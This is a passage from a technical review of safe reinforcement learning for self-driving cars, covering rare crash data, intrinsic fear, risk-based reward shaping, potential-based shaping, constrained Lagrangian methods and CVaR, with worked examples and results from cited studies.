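Here ρ is the fraction of samples that are critical. If ρ is one in a million, using all the data makes the variance at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng say the variance can grow "exponentially" with rarity, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so the variance ratio grows tenfold when critical events become ten times rarer.

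The extra assumption is that the squared size of an update is independent of whether the event is critical. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true early in training, when the network's weights are close to random, and that the theorem doesn't strictly need it in practice.

A large collision penalty breaks this assumption. In a basic policy-gradient method, the size of an update is proportional to the return. With a penalty of r = 80,000, crashes contribute about 80,000 to the average squared return and all other trips together contribute at most 1, so ignoring the other trips barely reduces the variance. With r = 1, a crash produces updates no larger than those from a completed trip, and the theorem's factor of 80,000 roughly applies. The 2016 argument therefore applies to training with a large penalty, where the noise comes from a few enormous updates. The curse of rarity fits a small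 penalty better, because millions of ordinary updates then obscure the few from crashes.

The assumption that normal events cancel out also suits safety testing better than it suits training a driving policy. In Liu and Feng's example, which comes from safety testing, a network controls the surrounding cars and learns to put the tested car in danger, so it has nothing to learn from uneventful driving. A driving policy has to learn to keep its lane and arrive on time as well as avoid collisions, and most of what it needs for those first two tasks is in the uneventful data.

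Even where both assumptions hold, ignoring normal data only removes noise. It doesn't produce more of the critical events the learner needs.

### Why crash records need near misses

In the 2022 version of their paper, Liu and Feng warn that defining the critical events as crashes and training only on those may not work. They say the data should also include near misses, in which the car was in danger but avoided a crash.

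In a made-up example, the car ahead stops suddenly 1,000 times. The agent brakes hard in 900 cases and crashes in 90 of them. It swerves in the other 100 and crashes in 50. The crash records contain 90 cases of braking and 50 of swerving, so braking looks more dangerous. Adding the 860 near misses shows that braking leads to a crash 10% of the time and swerving 50%.

A value-based method or a critic trained only on the crashes would learn that both actions lead to −r, which gives no basis for preferring either. The most basic policy-gradient method is an exception if every drive without a crash has a return of exactly zero, because such drives don't change the policy anyway. But few driving rewards meet this condition, and most current methods use a critic.

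Even a crash recording is only partly useful. Liu and Feng point out that the drive may be ordinary until another car does something dangerous, and that the steps before that point should count as normal. Someone therefore has to decide where the danger began, which they describe as a difficult problem that depends on the task.

### Forgetting why it was dangerous

As a policy gets safer, crashes and near misses become rarer, and an agent that has learned to avoid a danger can forget how to avoid it.

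DQN, for instance, trains on a store of recent steps. At ten steps a second and 50 km/h, a store of one million steps covers about 28 hours, or 1,400 km. A car that crashes once per 800,000 km would have a crash in its store less than 0.2% of the time. The rest of the time, the network trains only on safe driving. Each update changes weights that the network uses for every situation, so its estimates for dangerous situations can drift uncorrected. Keeping every step only delays this drift, because crashes become a shrinking fraction of the data.

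Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) showed this with a simple game in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A player on a slope can step left or right, and each step includes a little random noise. The player earns more reward higher up the slope but dies by going over the edge at the top. The best policy is to climb to a certain height and turn back whenever the player passes it. DQN learned this quickly, but as training continued, it switched to always stepping right and walked off the edge. On a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart, DQN kept failing, eventually at a constant rate.

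A larger penalty doesn't prevent this, because it has no effect once the crashes that carried it have left the store. Lipton and colleagues also tried retraining more often on the remembered failures, but that did no better than ordinary DQN.

Their remedy, "intrinsic fear", adds a second network that predicts danger. Whenever the agent fails, the last few situations before the failure go into a permanent store of dangerous situations, and earlier ones go into a store of safe situations. The second network trains on equal numbers from each, so it keeps seeing dangers that the agent no longer encounters. Its output, F, is between 0 and 1. The value that DQN learns for an action then becomes

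reward + value of the best next action − λ × F(next situation)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. A car that pulled into a short gap would lose reward immediately, even if it had not crashed in such a gap for a million kilometres.

On the slope, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes. These agents also balanced the pole far better than ordinary DQN and scored higher on three Atari video games. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the version with fear learned quickly. In *Asteroids*, the agent with fear scored higher and died less often. But in *Seaquest*, a submarine game, it scored higher and died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have been trading lives for points, which would mean that enough reward can outweigh the fear penalty, as it can any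 other penalty.

The results also depended on how many steps before a failure counted as dangerous. With five steps, some pole-balancing runs went well, but others kept failing because the predictor reacted too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues used 20 steps instead. For a car, the warning would have to come early enough to brake, and braking distance depends on speed.

Lipton and colleagues prove that fear lowers the average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters dangerous situations. If every reward is between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger at most a fraction ε of the time, the loss with an accurate predictor is at most λε, or 0.005 when λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. But they define a situation as dangerous if a failure is only a few steps away, and on a two-lane road an oncoming car is often a second away from a head-on collision, even when both drivers are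 doing everything right. By that definition, ε is large and the bound is too loose to be of much use.

The predictor can also make a car too cautious. Training it on equal numbers of safe and dangerous situations inflates its scores. If only one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, a situation equally typical of both stores gets a score of 0.5, although its true risk is about 0.001. The store of dangerous situations is also permanent, so a gap in which a half-trained policy crashed still counts as dangerous after the policy has learned to handle it.

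Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, tried a similar idea on a simulated three-lane highway. Their second network predicted how the traffic would move over the next few steps. If it predicted a collision or a gap that was too small, the agent immediately received a large penalty, so it could learn from danger before it occurred. They also stored safe and dangerous steps separately and trained on equal numbers of each. Across 3,000 test runs, the car had significantly fewer collisions than one with only a fixed safe-distance rule, but it still had some, and more in heavier traffic.

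Both methods still need examples. Intrinsic fear needs failures to fill its store, and the highway predictor learned from an earlier policy's drives, so it may be least accurate in the unusual situations that policy rarely met.

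## Rewarding safety before a collision happens

A developer can also write a formula that measures danger from positions and speeds, and deduct points whenever its value is high. This method doesn't require collecting examples of danger first. A car that follows a truck too closely loses points every time, not only on the rare drive when the truck brakes hard.

Researchers call this reward shaping, which means adding rewards that guide the learner towards good behaviour on top of those that measure the outcomes people want. The added rewards give the learner feedback on nearly every drive. But every formula for measuring danger is wrong in some situations, and a policy trained on the formula can learn its errors.

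### Formulas for danger

The simplest measure of safety is the distance to the nearest road user or obstacle. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists several driving rewards that use it, and Waymo researchers combined a distance-based reward with human demonstrations in 2022. Distance is an unreliable measure because it does not account for speed. Cars in a traffic jam can safely stand 2 metres apart, but a car approaching a stationary queue at 100 km/h cannot stop within 30 metres.

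Headway takes the car's own speed into account:

headway = gap / own speed

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres behind another vehicle, has a headway of one second. The headway formula leaves out the other vehicle's speed, so the car gets the same score whether that vehicle is pulling away or has stopped.

Time to collision uses the difference between the two speeds:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

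If a car is 20 metres from an obstacle and the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second, the time to collision is four seconds. A typical reward subtracts nothing when the time to collision is above a threshold and 1/(time to collision) when it is below. With a threshold above four seconds, the penalty would be 0.25 points at four seconds and 1 point at one second. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues prefer this measure to distance and headway because a short time to collision almost always means that the car has to act at once.

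A long time to collision is less informative. A car 5 metres behind a truck at 100 km/h has an infinite time to collision while both hold the same speed. If the truck then brakes at 8 m/s² and the car doesn't react, it hits the truck after 1.1 seconds.

The basic formula also assumes that both vehicles are on the same line. For crossing traffic, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, draw a circle around each vehicle and calculate when the circles will touch. If p is the position of one vehicle relative to the other, v is its relative velocity, and R₁ and R₂ are the radii, they solve this equation for t:

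|p + vt| = R₁ + R₂

Enclosing each car in a circle can produce false collisions. The circle around a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide has a radius of 2.4 metres, so two such cars passing each other in neighbouring 3.5-metre lanes would count as colliding. The researchers use the circles only where paths cross.

Braking distance catches the tailgating car that time to collision misses. The calculation comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. It assumes that the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates for a moment before its driver or software reacts, and then brakes gently:

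safe gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle in front, ρ is the reaction time, a is the car's acceleration during that time, b is the car's gentle braking and B is the hard braking of the vehicle in front. Abouelazm and colleagues set ρ to 0.3 seconds, a to 6 m/s², b to 4 m/s² and B to 8 m/s². With these values, the required gap is 7.4 metres when both vehicles travel at 22 km/h and about 70 metres when both travel at 100 km/h.

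The result is reliable only if the braking figures are accurate. On ice, a car might brake at only 1 m/s² and need four times the braking distance that the formula assumes. The formula can also be far too cautious. For oncoming vehicles, the safe gap is the sum of both stopping distances, which is about 195 metres when each drives at 90 km/h. Any two cars that meet on a country road at that speed would violate the limit for nearly four seconds, even if each stays in its own lane.

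A risk field avoids this by measuring the gap along the road and the gap to the side together. Abouelazm and colleagues calculate it as

risk = [((|dx| − cx)/rx)^Px + ((|dy| − cy)/ry)^Py + 1]^(−4)

The distances dx (along the road) and dy (to the side) are measured between the centres of the two vehicles. The vehicles touch at cx and cy, and rx and ry are the extra clearances the car should keep. The exponents Px and Py, which are 2 or 4, set how sharply the risk falls in each direction. The risk is 1 at contact and 1/16 when the car has the desired clearance in one direction and none in the other. With an exponent of 4, it is practically zero at twice that clearance.

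Code that implements this formula has to replace negative fractions with zero, as the original code presumably does. When one car is directly behind another, dy is 0, so the second fraction is negative. Without the replacement, raising that fraction to an even power makes it large and positive, and the risk comes out near zero even if the bumpers almost touch.

Even a correct risk field accounts only for positions and speeds. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian standing on the pavement and another stepping into the road. Both may be nearly the same distance from the car, but the car needs to brake only for the one stepping into the road.

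### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Shaping can go wrong even when it rewards something sensible. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent earned points for riding towards the goal but lost none for riding away from it, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a short row of steps in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If it also earns a bonus of 3 for every step forward, it gains 1 point overall each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. A car that earned points for increasing its distance from other vehicles could do the same by repeatedly moving closer and dropping back.

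Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that removes such loopholes. The developer gives every situation a number called its potential, Φ, which is low for bad situations and high for good ones. At each step the agent receives its normal reward plus

γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

The agent earns points when its situation improves and loses them when it gets worse. In the bicycle example, a step back now loses as many points as a step forward earns. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the general rule that, without discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero over any path that returns to its starting point.

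Shaping leaves the best policies unchanged because it changes the Q-value, or expected return, of every action in a given situation by the same amount, −Φ(present situation). Over a whole drive, every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains, with a minus sign. If pulling out was worth 0.3 more than staying behind the truck before shaping, it still is afterwards. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling all rewards, no other form of added reward guarantees that the best policies stay the best without further assumptions about the task.

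The guarantee has an awkward consequence for driving. Suppose a car closes in on a cyclist, gets very close, and then drops back. The developer has assigned a potential of 0 to normal driving, −2 to closing in, and −5 to being very close, and there is no discounting.

| What the car does | Potential afterwards | Added reward, potential-based | Added reward, direct penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes in | −2 | −2 | −2 |
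| Gets very close | −5 | −3 | −5 |
| Drops back | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | −7 |

The potential-based rewards penalize the car as it approaches, then cancel the penalty with an equal reward when it drops back, so the near miss doesn't change the car's total reward. The last column shows the more common approach, which penalizes the car at every step according to the level of danger. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* also distinguishes between rewarding the level of the potential and rewarding its improvement.

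The car recovers the lost reward even if it hits the cyclist. Without discounting, the theorem requires the potential to be 0 at the end of the episode, so a crash from a state with a potential of −5 also adds 5 to the reward. The collision penalty therefore still has to provide the whole deterrent. Leaving the potential at −5 after a crash would have the same effect as raising the collision penalty by 5.

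With discounting, the total is still zero, even though the car receives a small positive reward while it tailgates. At γ = 0.99, a car that stays at −5 receives 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05 points at every step. These points make up for the discounting of the +5 that the car gets later.

The car gets feedback earlier because it loses 2 points when it closes in, long before it could learn anything from a crash. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its Q-values. In effect, the developer gives the agent a first estimate of how dangerous each situation is, which the agent then corrects through experience.

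For a policy-gradient method, the potential acts as a baseline because it shifts the return from each step onwards by an amount that doesn't depend on the action. A hand-written potential can give a rough prediction from the first episode, whereas a critic has to learn from crashes. However, it can't remove the noise from whether a particular near miss ends in a crash.

Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a situation is its value under the best policy, which suggests how large potentials should be. With a collision penalty of 80,000, a situation that leads to a crash once in 10,000 times is worth about 8 points less than a safe one, so its potential should be about −8. Errors in this estimate can slow learning but don't change which policy is best, so a developer can use time to collision or a risk field as the potential despite their blind spots.

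### Hints that discourage the safe action

Few driving rewards have this protection. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed shaped the reward, and that two more arguably did. Eight of the ten papers they examined closely used shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it could change the best policy.

Some of the hints concerned other traffic, such as rewards for keeping a larger distance. Many were rules of thumb about good driving, such as penalties for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane, overlapping the oncoming lane or turning the steering wheel at all. One paper penalised having the turn signal on.

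A driver who follows these rules usually drives well. But when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably at the kerb, changing lanes may be the safest response, and a penalty for lane changes discourages it. One of the ten rewards took away 0.25 points for a lane change and 10 for a collision. If we ignore the reward lost when a crash ends the drive, a lane change raises the return only when it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 2.5 percentage points, but an alert human driver would change lanes to avoid a much smaller risk.

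True costs can also conflict with safety, since saving fuel discourages a driver from accelerating out of danger. But Knox and colleagues argue that if the weights are right, fuel counts for so little compared with a crash that the car makes the right trade-off. A smooth, centred path through the lane, by contrast, has no value of its own, so the car gains nothing by giving up safety for it.

Knox and colleagues found only one paper that discussed the harm reward shaping can do. Its simulated racing car didn't take the best line through bends because it was rewarded for staying in the middle of the track. In most of the other papers, readers can't tell whether crashes came from poor training or from a reward that made crashing worthwhile, because only three of the eight papers reported the return their policies achieved. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and the shaping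 reward separately and reporting the total for each.

### A reward built around a risk field

Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more careful risk penalty helps. They trained DQN agents in CARLA to cross intersections without traffic lights, using a camera and a laser scanner. In their reward, higher-priority goals have larger weights. Progress along the route and the risk penalty have a weight of 1, keeping to the desired speed and the lane centre has 0.25, and comfort has about 0.06. The agent loses 1 point for each step in which it breaks a traffic rule.

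Half of the risk penalty comes from a risk field with fixed clearances of 2 metres ahead and 0.5 metres to the side. The other half is based on braking distances, or on time to collision when paths cross. At any moment, the risk penalty includes only the most dangerous road user. The penalty for a collision is between 25 and 50 points, depending on speed, and the penalty for leaving the road is 50. There is no penalty for running out of time, so the car has no incentive to force its way through when it should wait.

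The most useful comparison is with an agent that had the same reward without the risk penalty. The researchers tested both at intersections that neither had seen in training, with different amounts of traffic:

| Traffic, as a share of the maximum | Collisions, without → with risk penalty | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 75% | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
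| 100% | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The collision rate fell by 21 percentage points on average, a relative drop of roughly 40%. The cars' average speed changed by less than 7% and almost none of them ran out of time, so they weren't avoiding collisions by staying still.

But between 38% and 54% of the drop in collisions was offset by more cars leaving the road. The researchers call this a necessary trade-off, but it seems to result from how the penalties are designed. The penalty for drifting half a lane from the centre is about 0.06 points per step, while the penalty from the fixed-clearance part of the risk field alone can be 0.5. The field measures the distance to vehicles and obstacles but not to the edge of the road, so a car can reduce its penalty by moving away from traffic until it has left the road.

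Even the best agent crashed in one out of five drives at walking-to-cycling speeds, so the experiment can't show whether a risk penalty helps a policy that crashes once in thousands of trips. The study also didn't include an agent with a simple distance or time-to-collision penalty, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required the more elaborate formula.

### Scoring danger with a vision-language model

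Huang and colleagues tried to capture information that positions and speeds leave out. Their system, DriveVLM-RL, uses vision-language models, which process images and text together. One of them, CLIP, measures how well a caption fits a picture. At every step, CLIP compares an overhead view of the traffic with two captions, "The road is clear with no car accidents" and "Two cars have collided with each other on the road." The safety score rises as the picture fits the first caption better and the second one less.

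A second component is meant to catch dangers that these captions don't cover. An object detector checks the front camera for people, cyclists, motorcycles and animals. When it finds one, a larger model uses the last few frames to describe the risk, such as a pedestrian crossing the road ahead. CLIP then measures how well that description fits the camera image, and a good fit lowers the safety score.

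The safety score sets a target speed, from zero in great danger up to the maximum on a clear road. The reward at each step is the product of four numbers between 0 and 1, for matching the target speed, staying near the lane centre, pointing along the road and not swaying. A car can't make up for a terrible score on one by doing well on the others, as it could if they were added. The models take 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond, which is too slow to control a car, but Huang and colleagues use them only during training.

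They trained the system in one CARLA town with 20 each of cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles, and compared its reward with 11 others. They trained each method three times and tested each trained version on ten new routes in the same town. The table includes a second experiment in which they set the collision penalty to zero.

| Reward | Reached the goal | Collisions per drive | Average impact speed |
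|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0.07 | 0.3 km/h |
| Hand-tuned sum of speed, safety and smoothness | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 km/h |
| VLM-RL, with the two fixed captions only | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 km/h |
| VLM-RL, no collision penalty | 40% | 0.13 | 4.6 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL, no collision penalty | 50% | 0.20 | 0.7 km/h |

The first row shows the parked-car problem again. With only a collision penalty, the car hardly moved. DriveVLM-RL reached the goal most often, in 17 of 30 drives, but was only slightly ahead of the hand-tuned reward, which reached it in 15. It collided twice as often as VLM-RL, though at much lower speeds. That advantage is uncertain, because the spread of the results implies that the average impact speed was about 5 km/h in one of the three runs and practically zero in the other two, where the car either hit nothing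 or had almost stopped.

Removing the collision penalty made little difference, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the safety score alone can teach a car to avoid collisions. That is partly right, but hitting another vehicle still ended the episode, and the loss of future rewards acted as an implicit penalty.

Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are a fairer test because this experiment neither deducted points for them nor ended the drive when they happened. DriveVLM-RL had 476 of these collisions during training, compared with 608 for VLM-RL and 556 for a reward that mainly encouraged smooth driving. This 14 to 22% reduction is some evidence that the descriptions help, but the count varied widely between runs. At least one such collision still occurred in 27% of the last 100 training episodes, so it would be misleading to call these policies safe.

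The method also depends on when the car gets its warnings. When the researchers queried the larger model on every frame, it produced false alarms on empty roads, such as warnings that a vehicle might suddenly appear. The success rate fell from 57% to 30%, and collisions rose from 0.20 to 0.50 per drive. When they used the safety score as the whole reward, without the terms for speed and steering, the car tended to stand still, because doing so satisfies the caption about a clear road. Each of these variants had only one training run. In four towns not used in training, the full system reached its goal in about 6% of drives, compared with 14% for a car trained with the reward for smooth driving.

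### Should the reward contain warnings at all?

Knox and colleagues follow a standard textbook rule that a reward should measure what the designer wants to happen, not how the designer thinks the agent should achieve it. By that rule, a near miss that harms nobody should get no penalty, and both of these designs are mistakes. Both penalize the car at every step for the level of danger, which can change which policy is best. The cars that left the road to get away from traffic show what this can look like.

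In a 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risk. One of their objections to a collision penalty alone is that a single drive full of near misses scores as well as a careful one. Over many drives, however, a policy that often comes within half a second of a crash will sometimes crash, so its average score will be lower than a careful policy's. With enough experience, the collision penalty would teach the car to keep its distance, but in ordinary traffic at human crash rates that would take many millions of trips.

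The main reason to use warnings is therefore to speed up learning, and potential-based shaping suits that purpose best because it can't change the goal. Neither study used it. A developer who prefers a direct risk penalty could phase it out as the policy improves, so that training ends with only the true reward. With either method, the collision penalty has to be large enough to discourage collisions without the warnings.

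Some close approaches are bad outcomes in themselves, though. Knox and colleagues point out that passengers feel afraid when a driver brakes late, even if the car stops in time. A cyclist whom a car misses by 20 centimetres surely suffers too. The true reward should include a permanent penalty for these events, based on how much people mind them rather than how much the penalty speeds up training. If the developer instead wants to guarantee that close approaches stay below a certain rate, a safety cost kept separate from the reward works better, because extra progress then can't make up for exceeding that rate.

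## Limiting risk directly instead of pricing it

With a fixed collision penalty, the developer chooses its size before training and finds out afterward how often the car crashes. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer instead chooses the highest acceptable rate of unsafe events, and the training algorithm searches for a penalty that keeps the policy within that limit.

### How training finds the penalty

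The simulator now returns a safety cost at every step as well as a reward. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If J is the expected return and J_C is the expected total cost of an episode, the task is to

maximise J, subject to J_C ≤ d

where d is the limit. If a collision costs 1 and ends the drive, J_C is the probability of a crash on one trip. For 10 km trips and one crash per 800,000 km, d is 0.0000125. The developer can write down that number without knowing what a trip is worth. It also states directly that the car must be at least as safe as a human driver.

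An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how maximizing return can conflict with limiting cost. One policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5, and the cost limit is 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first policy for its higher return, but only the second is within the limit.

The most common method combines the return and the cost in one formula, the Lagrangian:

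L = J − λ(J_C − d)

Here λ is a multiplier that can't go below zero. The algorithm alternates between two updates. It changes the policy to raise L, which is the same as ordinary training with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. Then it changes the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. A larger λ gives safety more weight relative to the agent's return.

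In the textbook example, λ starts at 0 and the first policy has the higher score. Its cost is 4 above the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 20/7, or about 2.9, the second policy has the higher score, because 70 − 5λ is then greater than 90 − 12λ. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes λ as "a learned penalty coefficient".

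The example also shows that λ can oscillate instead of settling. The second policy's cost is 3 below the limit, so λ falls until the first policy scores higher again. With only these two policies to choose from, λ would swing around 2.9 forever. A neural network can move gradually between policies, but Stooke and colleagues still saw the cost and the multiplier oscillate throughout training on a simulated robot. The plain update only adds up past violations, so λ peaks just after a long run of them, when the policy may already have improved.

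Their remedy, borrowed from control engineering, adds one term that reacts to the current violation and another that reacts to how fast the cost is changing. The update rule for λ then becomes a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. On the same robot, this damped the swings and greatly reduced the violations. Some oscillation remains, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller to reduce it further.

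### Is a limit better than a well-chosen penalty?

If λ ends up acting as a penalty, a developer could in principle guess its final value and skip the procedure that adjusts it during training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue against this in *Position* (2025) for any requirement that isn't negotiable. Because a penalty sets only a trade-off, finding one that gives the right level of risk usually takes several full training runs.

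They tested this on a small classification problem in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 hit it. The classifier trained with a multiplier was 84% accurate, against 74% for the nearest fixed penalty. They concede that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked.

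Some policies can't be selected by any fixed penalty. Suppose the textbook example had a third policy, with a return of 76 and a cost of 8. It would be the best of the three within the limit. But the first policy scores higher when the penalty is below 2.9, and the second scores higher when it is above 2.9, so no fixed penalty would select the third. The plain multiplier update has the same problem because it also trains with a single penalty at any moment. On a similar problem with one continuous variable, Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer only after adding a damping term like the one Stooke and colleagues use.

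Proponents of direct limits also argue that limits improve accountability. Raising a limit from one crash in 80,000 trips to one in 40,000 is visibly a decision to accept more crashes, and other people can object to it, whereas lowering a crash penalty from 80,000 to 40,000 looks like routine tuning.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a limit on the average crash rate doesn't guarantee safety in every situation. Suppose one trip in 800 includes a left turn at a blind bend. A car that crashes only on those turns, and on 1% of them, has one crash in 80,000 trips, which is exactly the limit. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to replace the multiplier λ with a function λ(s) that can take a different value in each situation, so the blind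 bend gets its own high penalty. But this leaves fewer crashes from which to learn each multiplier.

### Why a limit doesn't cure rarity

The multiplier update needs a measured cost, and for crashes that measurement is nearly useless. Suppose the limit is one crash per 100,000 episodes and the algorithm updates λ after every batch of 10,000. A policy exactly at the limit has an average of 0.1 crashes per batch, so about 90% of batches contain none:

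(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

After each of those batches, the measured crash rate is zero and λ falls a little. When a crash does occur, the measured rate is one in 10,000, or ten times the limit, and λ rises by nine times as much as it fell before. The rises and falls balance over many batches, but a single batch is weak evidence of how safe the policy is. A policy that crashes at ten times the limit still has no crashes in 37% of its batches, and one that crashes at a tenth of the limit has none in 99%.

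A small η averages out this noise, but slowly. When the policy crashes at exactly the allowed rate, measuring that rate to within 10% requires about 100 crashes, which take 10 million episodes, or 1,000 batches. Because the policy changes after every batch, the measurement describes a mixture of old policies.

Even a perfectly chosen λ wouldn't be enough. It sets how much a crash matters, but the agent also has to learn which actions to change. In a basic policy-gradient method, a batch without crashes provides no information about that, however large λ is, because λ is multiplied by zero crashes. If λ rises to about 80,000, the updates are also as noisy as with a fixed penalty of that size.

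Methods with a cost critic, a network that predicts future costs, can reuse information from earlier crashes, but the rarity of crashes biases the critic too. The agent favours actions with low predicted costs, including some whose costs the critic has underestimated. Li and colleagues found this bias in robot-navigation tasks with sparse costs. The critics underestimated costs early in training, and the robots exceeded the cost limit in both training and tests. They concluded that this bias was a bigger obstacle than how the robots explored.

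For these reasons, developers often limit events that are more common than crashes, such as near misses. If near misses are 1,000 times as common as crashes (a made-up ratio), a limit of one crash per 100,000 episodes is equivalent to one near miss per 100 episodes. At that limit, a batch of 10,000 episodes contains about 100 near misses, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%.

Predicted risk gives even more feedback, because a prediction such as 0.003 is available at every step, even when nothing happens. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) limits the probability of a safety violation, which a learned model of the traffic estimates. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) limits a predicted motion-safety cost and adjusts λ with a PID controller.

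The weakness of both approaches is that they no longer limit crashes themselves. A policy can halve its near misses by avoiding the harmless ones, or meet a limit on predicted risk where the prediction is wrong. Li and colleagues tried time to collision and a risk field as safety costs for driving. Both sped up learning at first, but the final policies were worse than those trained on a plain cost for unsafe events. The researchers suggest that each formula covers only certain kinds of danger and may have kept the agent from finding better solutions. They give no figures for these trials.

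### Learning the whole range of outcomes

Another way to make an agent more careful is to optimise something other than its average return. DQN learns only the expected return of each action, which can be the same for an action that is reliably mediocre and one that is usually excellent but occasionally disastrous. Distributional methods learn the distribution of possible returns instead. Quantile Regression DQN (QR-DQN), for example, might estimate 50 quantiles for each action, from nearly the worst return to nearly the best.

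QR-DQN normally averages all the quantiles to choose an action, so it is no more cautious than DQN in principle. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation*, Toadere (2025) changed it to average only the lowest 10%. Toadere trained each version five times on a simulated three-lane highway and tested every trained policy for 1,000 episodes. The collision rate was 20.4% with DQN, 15.4% with standard QR-DQN and 5.7% with the cautious version, while the average return hardly changed. With aggressive drivers nearby, the cautious version reduced collisions from 25.0% to 13.0%. But in denser traffic than it had trained in, it still crashed in 84.6% of episodes, compared with 86.8% for the standard version.

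These crash rates are very high, and the method would have trouble with low ones. The lowest of 50 quantiles lies at about the 1% point, so a crash that an action causes less than 1% of the time falls below it and doesn't affect the exact quantiles. Representing a crash that happens once in 80,000 trips would take at least 40,000 equally spaced quantiles.

### Optimising the worst trips

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, applies the same idea to whole episodes. It is the average return of the worst fraction α of them:

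CVaR_α = E[R | R ≤ q_α]

Here R is an episode's return, and q_α is the cutoff for the worst fraction α of returns. With α = 0.01, the agent tries to improve its average return over the worst 1% of episodes and ignores the rest.

A comparison in *Saute RL* (2022) shows how much an average can hide. It used a simulated robot car that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and it recorded safety costs during training:

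| Training method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Limit on the average, plain multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Limit on the average, PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on CVaR | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID version lowered the average cost by almost a third, but its worst 1% of episodes were worse than with no limit. Limiting the CVaR of the cost worked far better, though it lowered the task score by 8%. Sauté, the researchers' own method, adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes, and it did best on safety. But the hazards were common, so the comparison can't show how any of these methods would handle rare ones.

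For rare crashes, the arithmetic is less encouraging. In the example with 10 km trips (p = 0.0000125 and r = 80,000), crashes lower the average return by 1. All crashes fall within the worst 1% of trips, where they are 100 times as frequent, so they lower the 1% CVaR by

0.0000125 × 80,000 / 0.01 = 100

Training on only the worst 1% of trips makes crashes count much more relative to everything else. But in 80,000 trips, the worst 1% is 800 trips, of which only one is a crash and the other 799 are the slowest or least comfortable. The agent discards 99% of its data and still needs 8 million trips to see 100 crashes. The crash term is 100 times as large, and so is its noise. An ordinary penalty of 8 million would give crashes nearly the same weight without discarding any data.

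### When the agent can't see its successes

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) studies this waste of data and a separate problem that appears early in training. Suppose a half-trained car crashes on one trip in five and every crash has the same return. The worst 1% of trips are then all crashes with that return. The standard CVaR method multiplies the update from each of these trips by the difference between its return and the cutoff, which here is zero, so the car learns nothing. The method ignores the other trips, even though some may have been excellent. The paper calls this "blindness to success".

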